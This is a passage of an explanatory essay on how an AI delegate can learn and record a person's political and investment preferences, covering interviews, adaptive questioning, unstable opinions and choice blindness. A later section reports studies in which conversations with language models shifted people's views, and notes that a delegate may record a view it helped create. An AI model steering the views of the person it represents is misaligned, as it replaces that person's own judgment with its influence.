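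Someone who answers carelessly gets small weights on everything, just like someone who doesn't care about the issues. A weighted sum also lets enough of one thing make up for any loss of another, so a principal who would never vote to weaken a patient's right to refuse treatment needs a separate rule that forbids the delegate from doing so.

The Brazilian experiment also used paired comparisons, and Gudiño-Rosero reports that the fine-tuned models beat the left–right rule in 21 of 24 tests. For left-wing participants choosing Lula's proposals, every model was right at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the rule. The models could also predict choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the rule cannot do. When a principal's party is already known, asking about these same-candidate pairs is more informative than asking about pairs from different candidates.

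The main drawback is the number of questions. The 67 policies in that experiment make 2,211 possible pairs, more than any volunteer will answer.

### Past votes

Some principals have already made real decisions, such as votes, that a delegate can learn from. Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models predicted people's votes on new policy statements well from their earlier votes. A past vote is also stronger evidence than a statement of good intentions, since the person had to pick a side on a specific text.

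Most people who need a delegate have rarely voted. An investor who has never opened a company ballot has no voting history, and public elections use secret ballots, so the only record of how someone voted is their own memory. Votes also cover only the questions that appeared on a ballot.

The larger problem is that a vote doesn't show why she cast it. If the nurse voted against a water bond, she may dislike public debt, distrust that water district or think the pipes are fine. Each reason would lead her delegate to a different conclusion about the next school bond. The best use of her first five minutes is probably to explain each of her last few votes in one sentence. She should leave some votes out, though, so that they can be used to test the delegate later.

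### Open interviews

In an open interview, the principal can raise issues that nobody thought to ask about. The software in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) interviews people aloud about their lives, extracts the passages relevant to a policy, and estimates how far each person would support it. If the nurse describes an understaffed night shift, that helps estimate her support for a staffing measure. But she may still think a legal minimum is the wrong remedy, so the estimate is a guess until she confirms it.

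Park, Zou and colleagues (2024, revised 2026) ran the largest test of interviews, reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. The participants also filled in long surveys. A language model then used different parts of this material to predict their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes. The researchers removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interview or with other survey items.

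| What the model knew, or the rule used | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 59.3% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographics only | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Survey answers and interview | 72.8% |
| The same people's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The survey and the two-hour interview predicted people's answers about equally well, and each added information the other lacked. The self-description did no better than knowing nothing about the person. It covered background and personality, so a paragraph about politics might do better, but a principal shouldn't expect a general "about me" to be enough. The interviews did not improve predictions of what people did in economic games played for real money.

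Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, got a more discouraging result. An AI interviewer asked 46 adults ten open questions on topics including their values, fears and relationships, and followed up on their answers. The participants then chose what to do in 25 everyday dilemmas, each setting one value or obligation against another. The model predicted 40.0% of their answers with the full interview, compared with 39.2% when it knew nothing about the person and 40.7% for always guessing the most common answer. The study is small, but its margins of error make it unlikely that the interview improved predictions by more than about three percentage points.

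To find out why predictions were wrong, Su and colleagues had a second language model read the interview transcripts. For 85% of the wrong predictions, it found nothing that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. In a separate check, the second model didn't know what anyone had chosen. It found relevant material about half the time, but the option this material favoured was the person's real choice in only 35% of those cases. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right in 48% of them. People had described what they cared about, but that isn't enough to predict what they do when two of those things conflict.

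The two studies are compatible. Park's interviews covered politics, family and religion, and the survey measured attitudes on such subjects. Su's interviews covered character, but the dilemmas required decisions. A delegate needs to predict both kinds of answer. Voting on a minimum wage increase is much like answering a survey question, but a shareholder proposal that would cut emissions and close a plant is a dilemma, and an hour-long interview about the investor's childhood probably won't help predict that vote. Su and colleagues recommend asking what people have done in the past and giving them short scenarios that resemble the delegate's future decisions and force a trade-off. Their own fixed follow-up questions partly took this approach and did not improve predictions, and the recommendation itself is still untested.

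### Interviews that adapt to the answers

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a language model follow up on people's answers, as human interviewers do. They called the method generative active task elicitation. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, questioned people for up to five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the group, it invented cases for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open ones. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled existing articles. GPT-4 then predicted how the study's 388 participants would answer new cases.

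Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the written paragraph on all three subjects, although there were too few participants to be confident in the result for bread. People generally found answering questions no harder than writing, and often easier. Written rules can also mislead. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu.

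GPT-4 chose its questions by its own judgment, and Li and colleagues suggested that later systems could measure uncertainty explicitly. Several groups have since done this with *expected information gain*, which estimates how much an interviewer is likely to learn from a question before asking it. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces the measure to a 1956 paper by Lindley.

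The calculation needs a measure of uncertainty. For a set of possibilities with probabilities *p*, the entropy is *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, in units called bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and something certain has 0. The expected information gain of a question is

*EIG* = *H*(answer) − average *H*(answer, if the truth about the voter were known)

A question is worth asking only if its answer is uncertain. But the formula subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew the voter's views perfectly, because that part is noise.

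Suppose a delegate has three hypotheses about a voter's view of rules that make companies disclose information: the voter supports any such rule (probability 0.4), only cheap ones (0.4), or none (0.2). Under each hypothesis, the voter gives the answer that fits it 90% of the time. The delegate can ask about a cheap rule or a costly one.

- **The cheap rule.** A voter of either of the first two kinds should say yes. The chance of a yes is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which has an entropy of 0.83 bits. The noise in a 90%-reliable answer is 0.47 bits, so the question is worth about 0.36 bits.
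- **The costly rule.** Only a voter who supports any rule should say yes. The chance of a yes is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, with an entropy of 0.98 bits. Subtracting the same 0.47 leaves about 0.51 bits.

The delegate should therefore ask about the costly rule. It then updates each hypothesis by multiplying its old probability by the chance of the answer if that hypothesis is true, and dividing by the overall chance of the answer. After a yes, for instance, the probability of "supports any rule" rises from 0.4 to 0.4 × 0.9 / 0.42 = 0.86.

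| Hypothesis | Before asking | Costly rule: yes | Costly rule: no | Cheap rule: yes | Cheap rule: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports any rule | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Only cheap rules | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.69 |

(Some columns don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.) If the voter had said yes to the cheap rule, the delegate could not have told the two most likely hypotheses apart. If the voter says no to the costly rule, a follow-up about the cheap one is worth 0.46 bits, so the delegate should ask it. If the voter says yes, the same follow-up is worth only 0.11 bits, and the delegate might as well change the subject.

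Now suppose the question about the costly rule contains a double negative, and voters give the answer they mean only 60% of the time. The chance of a yes becomes 0.48, so the answer is even harder to predict than before. But nearly all of that uncertainty comes from confusion about the wording, and the answer gives only 0.03 bits of information about what the voter prefers. An interviewer who chose the question with the least predictable answer would therefore pick the badly worded one.

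In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) point out that most earlier systems made this mistake. In their system, a language model lists hypotheses that fit the answers so far and drafts several questions. The system then estimates the expected information gain of each question and asks the one with the highest estimate. On the guessing game 20 Questions, it succeeded 37 percentage points more often, on average, than the same models did when just told to ask good questions. It also helped to learn film tastes from five multiple-choice questions, whereas choosing the questions with the least predictable answers did not. Language models played the users in all these tests, and real people may be less consistent.

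The calculation also assumes that one of the listed hypotheses is true. A voter who supports disclosure rules only for large companies fits none of the three above. The delegate's probabilities will still add up to 1, and with enough answers the delegate may become confident in a false hypothesis.

*Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) shows this happening with real answers. Wang and colleagues described each new person as a mixture of 2,058 profiles, and tried to predict 5 answers in a survey of values by asking some of 86 other questions. They scored the predictions by log loss, which penalises giving a low probability to the answer the person gave, so lower is better. After five questions, the adaptive method scored 1.019 and a carefully chosen fixed set scored 1.039. After twenty, the fixed set scored better, at 0.977 against 0.999. Wang and colleagues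 think the adaptive method settled too early on the wrong kind of person and then chose questions to refine that mistaken guess, while the fixed set kept covering different ground. Asking all 86 questions gave a worse score (0.998) than asking the 20 in the fixed set.

Keswani and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations. Choosing the most informative comparison each time usually reduced the number of questions needed when the artificial respondents were stable and the model suited them. When respondents changed their minds drastically and the cases had many features, this method did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes did worse.

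Conversational follow-ups have a similar record. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned homeowners to answer questions about windows and doors, either from an AI interviewer that followed up on their answers or from a fixed spoken list. The AI interviews produced more words (952 against 609 on average) and more distinct customer needs (238 against 188 in total). But models built from the two kinds of interview predicted people's ratings of advertisements equally well, scoring 0.743 and 0.742. In Su's study, 26 people answered both adaptive and fixed follow-ups, and the predictions were again about equally accurate. In Deng's study, giving the model the person's response to a similar advertisement, which is easy to collect, did improve its predictions of their ratings.

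Adaptive questions are therefore most useful when there is time for only a few, or when the aim is to find concerns the designer hadn't thought of. People's patience matters too. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) found an AI interview more engaging than a standard survey, yet many said they would prefer the survey next time. That preference was strongest among those who had typed their answers, while those who had chosen to speak preferred the interview.

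### Thirty students train their own agents

Hall, Fleming and Mayhew (2026), in *Training AI to Govern for Us*, tried elicitation on actual shareholder proposals. Before a class at Stanford, thirty undergraduates voted yes or no on ten proposals, without knowing that their votes would later serve as a test. In class, each student then trained an agent by talking to Claude about how they would vote. The system saved each student's answers in a file, and the agent, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, read the file before voting on the same ten proposals.

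Hall and colleagues had expected the students to give short answers and leave the rest to Claude. Many were more inventive, and the class report describes five approaches:

- One student noticed after about twenty questions that Claude kept returning to subjects she had already covered. She asked for ten quick questions that it expected her to find hard, and it moved on to gun control and healthcare.
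- Another told Claude to argue with him, to see whether he could defend his answers. Claude summarised what it had learned from time to time, and he responded to the summaries.
- A third answered only five questions, but each answer set out a framework with its evidence, its exceptions and its limits. His rule on emissions also covered deforestation, for example, but not investment policies labelled "ESG" (environmental, social and governance).
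- A fourth let Claude run the interview, then asked what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on things he hadn't mentioned. It identified a general preference for transparency over restrictions, which he had never put into words.
- A fifth had Claude read the newsletters she follows and write a "constitution" for her agent from them.

On average, the agents matched 62% of their students' votes, compared with about half for coin-flipping. Two agents matched all ten votes: those of the student who asked for hard questions and the student who asked for an argument. Hall and colleagues call these approaches "a good path forward" but say they need repeated tests.

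The exercise can't show which approach is best. The students picked their own, and those who thought to ask for hard questions may also have had clearer views, which any method would capture. The report describes one student for each approach and gives individual scores only for the two perfect agents, so readers can't tell how the framework or the newsletters did. It also omits how many other students asked for hard questions or arguments and got poor results. Ten votes are also very few, as the discussion of testing will explain. To compare the methods, the class would have to assign them at random, give each the same amount of time, and test the agents on many more proposals.

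Another problem with the fifth approach is that people read writers they disagree with, so a constitution based on a reading list may reflect the writers' views better than the reader's.

### Importance, exceptions and trade-offs

When the class later put its agents into a mock legislature, one student's agent changed sides on the proposal she cared about most. She suspected that she had told it what she believed but not how strongly. Few of the students had thought to include the strength of their views, and a questionnaire of yes-or-no positions would not have recorded it either.

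The easiest way to ask about importance is a scale from 1 to 5, like the one in the German survey. But a voter can mark every issue "very important", and then the delegate can't tell which to put first. If the nurse has 100 points to divide among the issues instead, giving more to one leaves less for the others. Keswani and colleagues mention ranking and bidding as other ways to go beyond a choice between two options.

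For exceptions, the delegate has to ask about cases near the edge of a rule, because people often don't think of them unprompted. For trade-offs, it can hold everything else fixed and raise the price until the answer changes. The nurse's half hour might then look like this:

> 1. Here are eight measures like the ones you will vote on. How would you vote on each, and why? *(positions and reasons, 10 minutes)*
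> 2. Divide 100 points among these six issues according to how much you care about the result. *(importance, 3 minutes)*
> 3. You supported every rule that makes hospitals publish information. Describe one that you would oppose. *(exceptions, 5 minutes)*
> 4. Would you support publishing staffing levels for every ward if it cost your hospital $100,000 a year? What about $1 million, or $5 million? *(trade-offs, 5 minutes)*
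> 5. Is there anything that would make you vote against a measure, whatever else it offered? *(fixed limits, 2 minutes)*
> 6. Here are three rules I have inferred from your answers, and how I would vote on two new measures because of them. What have I got wrong? *(correction, 5 minutes)*

The eight measures come first and take the most time because the evidence favours questions that resemble the real decisions. They should be the same for everyone and cover different subjects, so that an early misunderstanding is less likely to misdirect the rest of the interview. The delegate adapts only in questions 3, 4 and 6, where what to ask depends on what the nurse says and can't be written in advance. No one has tested this combination, so the timings and order are a starting point.

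Comparing a person's answers can also reveal inconsistencies. Suppose the nurse gives 50 of her 100 points to staffing but stops supporting the staffing measure once it costs $100,000. The delegate should show her both answers and ask which one to follow. She may have misread the question, or she may care about staffing but doubt that publishing the numbers would help, which the delegate should record. She may also not know which answer to follow.

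## When the person has no settled preference to find

When the delegate shows the nurse her two conflicting answers about staffing, she will probably choose one of them, but she may not have held that view before the delegate asked. An interview can accurately record an answer that she wouldn't give next week.

A person's answer can be unreliable for at least four reasons. The delegate can't tell from a single answer which ones apply, so it has to ask again.

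| What is wrong | What happens when the delegate asks again |
|---|---|
| The nurse had no opinion before the question | She switches sides unpredictably, and says "don't know" if the delegate offers that answer |
| Her opinion depends on the wording | She repeats her answer to the same wording, and switches when the wording or the order of the questions changes |
| Her opinion has changed | She gives one answer for a while, then the other, and stays there |
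| She has an opinion but misstates or hides it | Her answers agree with one another, but not with her reasons, her votes or what she says in private |

### Answers with no opinion behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse proposed that many survey answers don't reflect any opinion. He was studying Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Smith (1981) recounts in *Nonattitudes* that answers two years apart were only loosely related, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match. Real changes of mind could hardly explain this. Overall support for each policy barely moved, so switches in one direction would have had to cancel out switches in the other almost exactly. Real changes should also build up over time, but answers four years apart were usually as closely related as answers two years apart.

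Converse suggested that some people have a fixed opinion and the rest pick an answer at random, to be polite to the interviewer or to hide their ignorance. This model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, about the government's role in power and housing, and came fairly close on the others. It implied that up to 80% of people had no real position.

Suppose 80% of voters toss a coin to answer a yes-or-no question and 20% have an opinion. If a delegate asks everyone twice, the 20% all repeat their answer, and so do half of the coin-tossers. That makes 60% of voters look consistent, but only a third of them have an opinion. Among voters who give the same answer three times, half have an opinion. That share passes 90% only after seven identical answers.

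People also give opinions on subjects they know little about. Smith cites a 1978 Gallup poll in which 96% had an opinion on how important a balanced federal budget was. A quarter of the sample didn't know whether the budget was balanced, another 8% wrongly thought it was, and only 3% knew roughly how large the deficit was. When interviewers offer "don't know" as an explicit choice, the share of people who choose it typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points. A delegate that offers only yes and no will therefore record answers from many people who have no opinion.

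Smith objects to dividing people sharply into those with opinions and those without. Someone who has never thought about a water bond may understand the question, consider it for ten seconds and give an answer that reflects her first reaction, which is a weak opinion rather than a random choice.

### Answers people put together on the spot

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue instead that most people have reasons on both sides of most issues, and that they answer a question from whichever reasons are in their mind at that moment, which are more likely to be recent thoughts. In January and again in June 1980, the same Americans were asked about relations with Russia and the level of government services. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

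To see what people were thinking, Zaller and Feldman used a survey of 457 people in May 1987 and 360 in June. Half answered and explained right afterward what they had been thinking, and half talked about the issue before answering. One teacher wanted more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

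Among people who explained their answers afterwards, those whose reasons about government aid to Black Americans all pointed the same way repeated their answer 96% of the time. People whose reasons were evenly split did so 57% of the time, which is close to chance, but there were only seven of them. Conflict within a single interview barely predicted who would switch later. The teacher wasn't torn in either conversation, so a delegate can't find this problem by asking the nurse whether she feels torn.

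The theory also explains why the wording and order of questions affect people's answers. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States. When the interviewer first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, 73% said yes to admitting communist reporters, presumably because they now had fairness in mind. But Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, found that reframing the question changed the pattern of support in only two of four issue areas.

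This complicates the mirroring role, because the vote the nurse would cast today depends partly on how the ballot describes the measure. If the delegate asks only in its own words, her answer may differ from the vote she would cast in the booth, so it should use the ballot's wording at least once.

A *constructed preference* is psychologists' term for one that a person works out in response to a question, an idea most associated with Paul Slovic. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention two cases. In one, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. In the other, Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles and then argued for one of the answers, and some people changed their minds about which choice was rational.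 An investor may be just as easy to sway when a delegate asks how many dollars a climate report is worth.

It can be hard to tell whether someone is constructing an answer on the spot or concealing a settled view. In 1986 a *New York Times* poll put President Reagan's approval among Black Americans at 37%, while a *Washington Post* poll soon afterwards put it at 23%. The *Post* used Black interviewers, who told people that the study was about the attitudes of Black Americans. Some people may have concealed their real view in one of the polls. Zaller and Feldman think it equally possible that they were unsure, and that the introduction made them give more weight to one consideration. A delegate faces the same uncertainty if the nurse criticizes her hospital more when she answers at home than when she uses a hospital computer.

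### The same moral choice, ten times

Political surveys usually leave months or years between interviews. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues repeated questions over two weeks in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024). They used paired comparisons, which are often used to teach AI systems people's values. Participants chose which of two patients should get a kidney, in 60 cases per session for up to ten sessions. Six cases recurred, with the patients and their details in a different order.

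People gave the same answer to the easy repeated cases over 99% of the time. In one hard case, patient A would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain twenty years and could work longer hours, but had no dependents, had waited three years and was obese. The group split 53% to 47%. On average, people gave their own more frequent answer 86% of the time. At that rate, someone would give the same answer on two separate occasions only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). Of the 52 people in the main analysis, five never changed their answer to any of the six cases.

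People don't seem to have switched answers out of carelessness. On that hard case, they took an average of 13.7 seconds to give their less usual answer and 9.1 seconds to give their usual one. They switched most when the two patients were nearly equal by their own standards, as estimated from all their choices. They may have been indifferent, in which case their standards never changed, though it would still matter to the patients who got the kidney.

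Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each session's answers. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible cases, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. The models were imperfect, so even those trained on an artificial chooser who always followed the same rules agreed on only 89%. The models used to compare different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, so the comparison probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others. Still, delegates built from interviews with the same person on different days could differ noticeably.

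The participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake, and many dropped out, so doctors or patients might answer more consistently. But people's tendency to switch answers on close calls is a problem for the interviews in the previous section. An adaptive interviewer looks for close calls, as did the student who asked Claude for hard questions, because they reveal the most about where a person draws the line. A single answer is also least reliable in these cases. Keswani and colleagues therefore advise developers to estimate how much people's answers will vary before relying on adaptive questioning.

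### The case for steadier opinions

Other researchers think that people do have opinions and the questions measure them badly. Christopher Achen re-examined Converse's data in 1975 and concluded, in a sentence Smith quotes, that "Measurement error is primarily a fault of the instruments not the respondents." If a question is vague, a person with a steady view may give a different answer each time. Smith accepts that this happens but sees little reason to believe that it accounts for all the variation.

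If Achen is right, averaging several questions should help, because their errors partly cancel out. When each question measures the same attitude equally well and the errors are independent, the correlation between a person's average score on two occasions is

*r*ₖ = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *r* is the correlation for a single question and *k* is the number of questions. If *r* is 0.4, about what Converse found, five questions raise it to 0.77 and ten raise it to 0.87.

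Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged people's answers to survey questions on broad areas such as moral issues or the government's role in the economy. They found that the averaged views became steadily more stable as the number of questions grew, and could come close to the stability of party loyalty. The averaged views also predicted presidential votes much better than single answers did.

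That result helps anyone building a delegate, but Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2018) describe it as applying to broad "issue domains", and people vote on particular measures. The nurse may consistently believe that government should do more about health care but have no view on the bond for a new clinic.

The political scientist Benjamin Lauderdale and co-authors divide the variation in people's answers into three parts. One is predictable from a person's other political views, one is peculiar to the person but stable, and one changes from one occasion to the next. A delegate can estimate the predictable part from a few broad questions. It should spend most of the interview on the stable views that are peculiar to the nurse, since it has no other way to find them. More questions won't help it predict an answer that changes each time.

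Averaging doesn't settle which theory is right about the cause of the instability, because Zaller and Feldman's theory also implies that people have stable leanings. Suppose 80% of an investor's reasons favour disclosure rules. He will say yes 80% of the time if he answers from one reason picked at random, and about 90% of the time if he thinks of three and follows the majority. Both theories therefore support asking several questions, but they differ on whether better wording will fix the instability. It probably won't for a specific measure on which the investor has reasons on both sides.

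### Defending a view one never gave

In the last step of the interview plan for the nurse, the delegate reads back the rules it has inferred and asks what it got wrong. This check depends on her noticing a mistake, and people often miss much larger ones.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, showed this with a magic trick. (This is Lars Hall of Lund University in Sweden, not the Andrew Hall who taught the Stanford class.) They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Half the participants rated general principles, and the other half rated issues then in the Swedish news. When a participant turned the page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and uncovered statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email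 should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which were reversed.

Participants corrected just under half of the reversed answers, and 69% of participants missed at least one. The missed reversals moved people's positions by 4.4 points on average. Even when people had chosen 1 or 9, the most extreme ratings, they missed nearly a third of the reversals. Three independent raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations. For 53% of participants, all three agreed that at least one explanation argued for the opposite of what the person had first said.

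People who said they had strong moral views were no better than others at catching the reversals. Those who called themselves politically active noticed more reversals on current issues than on general principles, so involvement in a subject may help.

The participants may still have had views. They trusted a form in their own handwriting, and most people who find a wrong mark on a form they filled in assume that the mistake was theirs. The nurse will be in much the same position when she looks at a record that appears to be her own. If the delegate has recorded the opposite of what she thinks, she may approve it, give a good reason for it, and even come to believe it. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that immediately after the swap, people in such experiments sometimes like the swapped-in option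 more.

A safer check would show her each rule next to its opposite, without indicating which one is in her record, and ask her to choose. If she picks the one that isn't in her record, either the delegate misrecorded her view or she doesn't have one on that issue.

### Three votes and more than one explanation

A run of past votes can be as hard to interpret as a single one. Suppose an investor voted for three shareholder proposals that would make companies publish their political donations, their emissions, and the gap between executive and staff pay. He may want transparency, or he may distrust management and support anything that makes life harder for executives. Both explanations fit all three votes, and would fit a hundred more votes for disclosure equally well.

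A fourth proposal can show whether the investor distrusts management or wants transparency. It would create an independent committee to review executives' expenses but keep its findings secret. He should vote yes if he distrusts management and no if he wants transparency. He might also be voting yes on everything without reading it.

The table assumes starting probabilities of 45% for each of the first two explanations and 10% for the third. It also assumes that an investor who fits either of the first two explanations votes accordingly 90% of the time.

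| Explanation | Before any votes | After three yes votes | Fourth vote is yes | Fourth vote is no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants transparency | 45% | 43% | 8% | 90% |
| Distrusts management | 45% | 43% | 69% | 10% |
| Votes yes on everything | 10% | 13% | 23% | 0% |

(The second column doesn't add up to 100% because of rounding.) If the investor says no, transparency is very likely the explanation. If they say yes, distrust is the favoured explanation, but careless voting also becomes more likely than before. To test for careless voting, the delegate would need a proposal that the investor should reject under both of the other explanations.

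Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, without further assumptions, even a large set of well-chosen votes cannot rule out every explanation but the true one. They describe a person's behaviour as the product of a *reward function* *R*, which is what the person wants, and a *planner* *p*, which is how they turn wants into actions, including their habits and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any *R*, there is some *p* that would produce that behaviour from that *R*. For example, the investor could want secrecy and reliably vote against his own wishes.

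That sounds absurd, and the usual answer is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that this doesn't help. Some useless explanations are among the shortest. For example, the investor may have no wants and just happen to vote as he does, or he may want nothing except to cast exactly these votes. A sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, which reverses both what the person wants and how well they pursue it. (That sensible explanations are longer than the useless ones is something Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but do not prove.)

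People understand one another because they share assumptions, such as that a voter usually votes for what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and a delegate needs them too. Asking the investor for his reasons gives the delegate more evidence, but it must assume that he knows his reasons and reports them honestly. The Swedish experiment suggests that this is a lot to assume. The delegate can check a stated reason by testing whether it predicts his vote on the secret committee.

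### When the interviewer suggests the principle

When Claude told one of the Stanford students that he preferred transparency to restrictions, it may have identified a view he already held, or it may have given him an appealing sentence to adopt. His agreement can't show which, since people readily agree with views they never had. *Training AI to Govern for Us* reports that the class often wasn't sure what it thought. Sometimes a principle felt right once Claude had written it down, and at other times it felt like "letting Claude do the thinking for us".

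The students had voted on ten proposals before they talked to Claude, which allows a better test. If the transparency principle predicts the student's earlier votes better than a rival principle does, he probably already held something like it. If it predicts only his later votes, he may have got it from Claude. Ten votes would rarely be enough to tell these cases apart, and the two principles would have to predict different votes on some of the proposals.

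Conversations with AI can shift political views. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each chat with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A quarter, the control group, talked about travel. The rest each spent about ten minutes discussing one of 12 topics with a model that had no instructions to persuade them. The topics covered 65 proposals on subjects including taxes, voting, energy and AI chatbots.

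About 44% of the people who discussed policy said that their views had changed. On a scale from 0 to 10, their positions moved by an average of 0.94 points on national policy questions and 1.30 points on questions about chatbots. Some of that movement would have happened anyway, because people rarely give the same rating twice, but their views shifted significantly more than the control group's. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the six models. They describe the shifts as modest compared with those in a 2025 study in which Hackenburg and colleagues instructed models to persuade.

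The direction of the shifts was more reassuring, because proposals that had gained support in earlier deliberative polls also tended to gain it after the AI conversations. Those polls had asked the same 65 questions of people who received balanced briefings and took part in small-group discussions. The control group showed no such pattern. Hewitt and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' influence was broadly healthy. Deliberation had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on average, while the AI conversations left it about the same.

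An average like this is little help in judging whether the nurse changed her own view for a good reason. The experiment also used older models than people use now. In the mirroring role, any change in her view during the interview is a problem, because the delegate will record a view it helped to create. The simplest protection is to have her vote on the sample measures before any discussion, and to keep those answers even if she changes her mind later. The debate and devil's-advocate methods that some students liked should come after the vote.

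### What the delegate can do about it

Repeating every question would try the nurse's patience, and most don't need repeating. Boerstler and colleagues think asking once is enough when the preference is likely to be clear, or when 80% to 90% consistency will do. They recommend repeating difficult questions whose answers have serious consequences. The delegate could come back a week later to the measures where she hesitated or where the price nearly changed her answer. It should reverse the wording and change the order, so that she has to think about the question again instead of remembering what she said.

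The second round might go like this:

| Measure | First answer | A week later | What the delegate does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals must publish staffing levels | Yes | Yes | Votes yes |
| Rent control | Yes to "protect tenants from steep increases" | No to "limit what owners may charge" | Shows her the ballot's wording with the best argument on each side, and asks again |
| Closing a prison | No | Yes, after talking to someone who worked there | Records the new view and its date, and confirms it before the vote |
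| Limiting strikes by hospital staff | No objection, on a hospital computer | No objection, on the same computer | Notices that she has twice voted for union-backed measures, and asks her to answer from home |
| Merging two water districts | Yes | No, and she can't say why | Records that she has no view |

The delegate should record how sure it is along with the answer. If a person has said yes to similar questions three times out of four, a probability of 0.75 describes her better than a plain yes, and the fund voting scheme described earlier could use that number directly. The delegate should also record why it is unsure. A voter who has never thought about prisons and a voter who sees strong arguments on both sides may both get 0.5, but a page of background is likely to help only the first.

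If the person cares about the result and has the time, it is worth letting her study the issue before she answers. The material should come from both sides, and the delegate shouldn't write all of it, since ten minutes with a model can be enough to change someone's mind. Her answer after studying is closer to her informed vote than to the vote she would have cast beforehand, so the mandate has to specify which of the two to use.

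The nurse's mandate already covers the water district merger. It is a technical matter on which she has no view, so rule 2 lets the delegate use its judgment. Rent control falls under rule 1, and because her record on it is contradictory, rule 5 requires the delegate to ask her. But if she still has no view after reading the arguments, asking again the night before the vote will only produce whatever is on her mind that evening. In that case she should remove rent control from the delegate's mandate, and the delegate should abstain.

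## Recording the preferences in a form the delegate can use

After the interview and a second round of questions a week later, the nurse's delegate has several pages of answers. The next measure it votes on may be one neither the nurse nor the delegate thought of. Its vote will depend on which answers it kept and in what form.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that no set of inputs fully captures a person, so any record leaves something out. The five main forms of record leave out different things.

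| Form of record | How it produces a vote | Can the principal read and correct it? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of past votes | The delegate finds the past proposals most like the new one and votes the same way | She can read all of it and add her reasons | The votes come without reasons, so the delegate may match proposals on the wrong feature |
| Structured file of positions and rules | The delegate looks for a rule that fits the proposal, then checks the exceptions | Yes, one line at a time | No rule fits, or a rule fits the wording but not its purpose |
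| Free-text statement of principles | A language model reads the statement and the proposal, and works out what follows | Yes, but a changed sentence may affect votes she wasn't thinking about | Vague wording leaves room for the model's own opinion |
| Statistical model | A formula multiplies each feature of the proposal by a weight and adds up the results | She can read the weights if there are few of them, but usually corrects them by answering more questions | It ignores anything the designer didn't include as a feature |
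| Fine-tuned weights | The model answers from patterns it learned in training | No, she can only supply more examples and have it trained again | It may do badly on unfamiliar subjects, and nobody can look up why |

In practice, a language model often reads the first three forms in the same way. Each Stanford student's agent, for example, read the whole preference file as part of its prompt, so it could interpret the entries freely. The agents in *Habermolt* (2026), a public platform for deliberation, also start from a record of the person's views.

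A long list of votes may contain too much irrelevant material, so the delegate has to select the relevant votes. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) tests two ways of selecting past answers. One retrieves answers to questions that share words with the new question. The other retrieves answers to questions with a similar meaning, which helps when related questions use different words.

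### One view on emissions, written three ways

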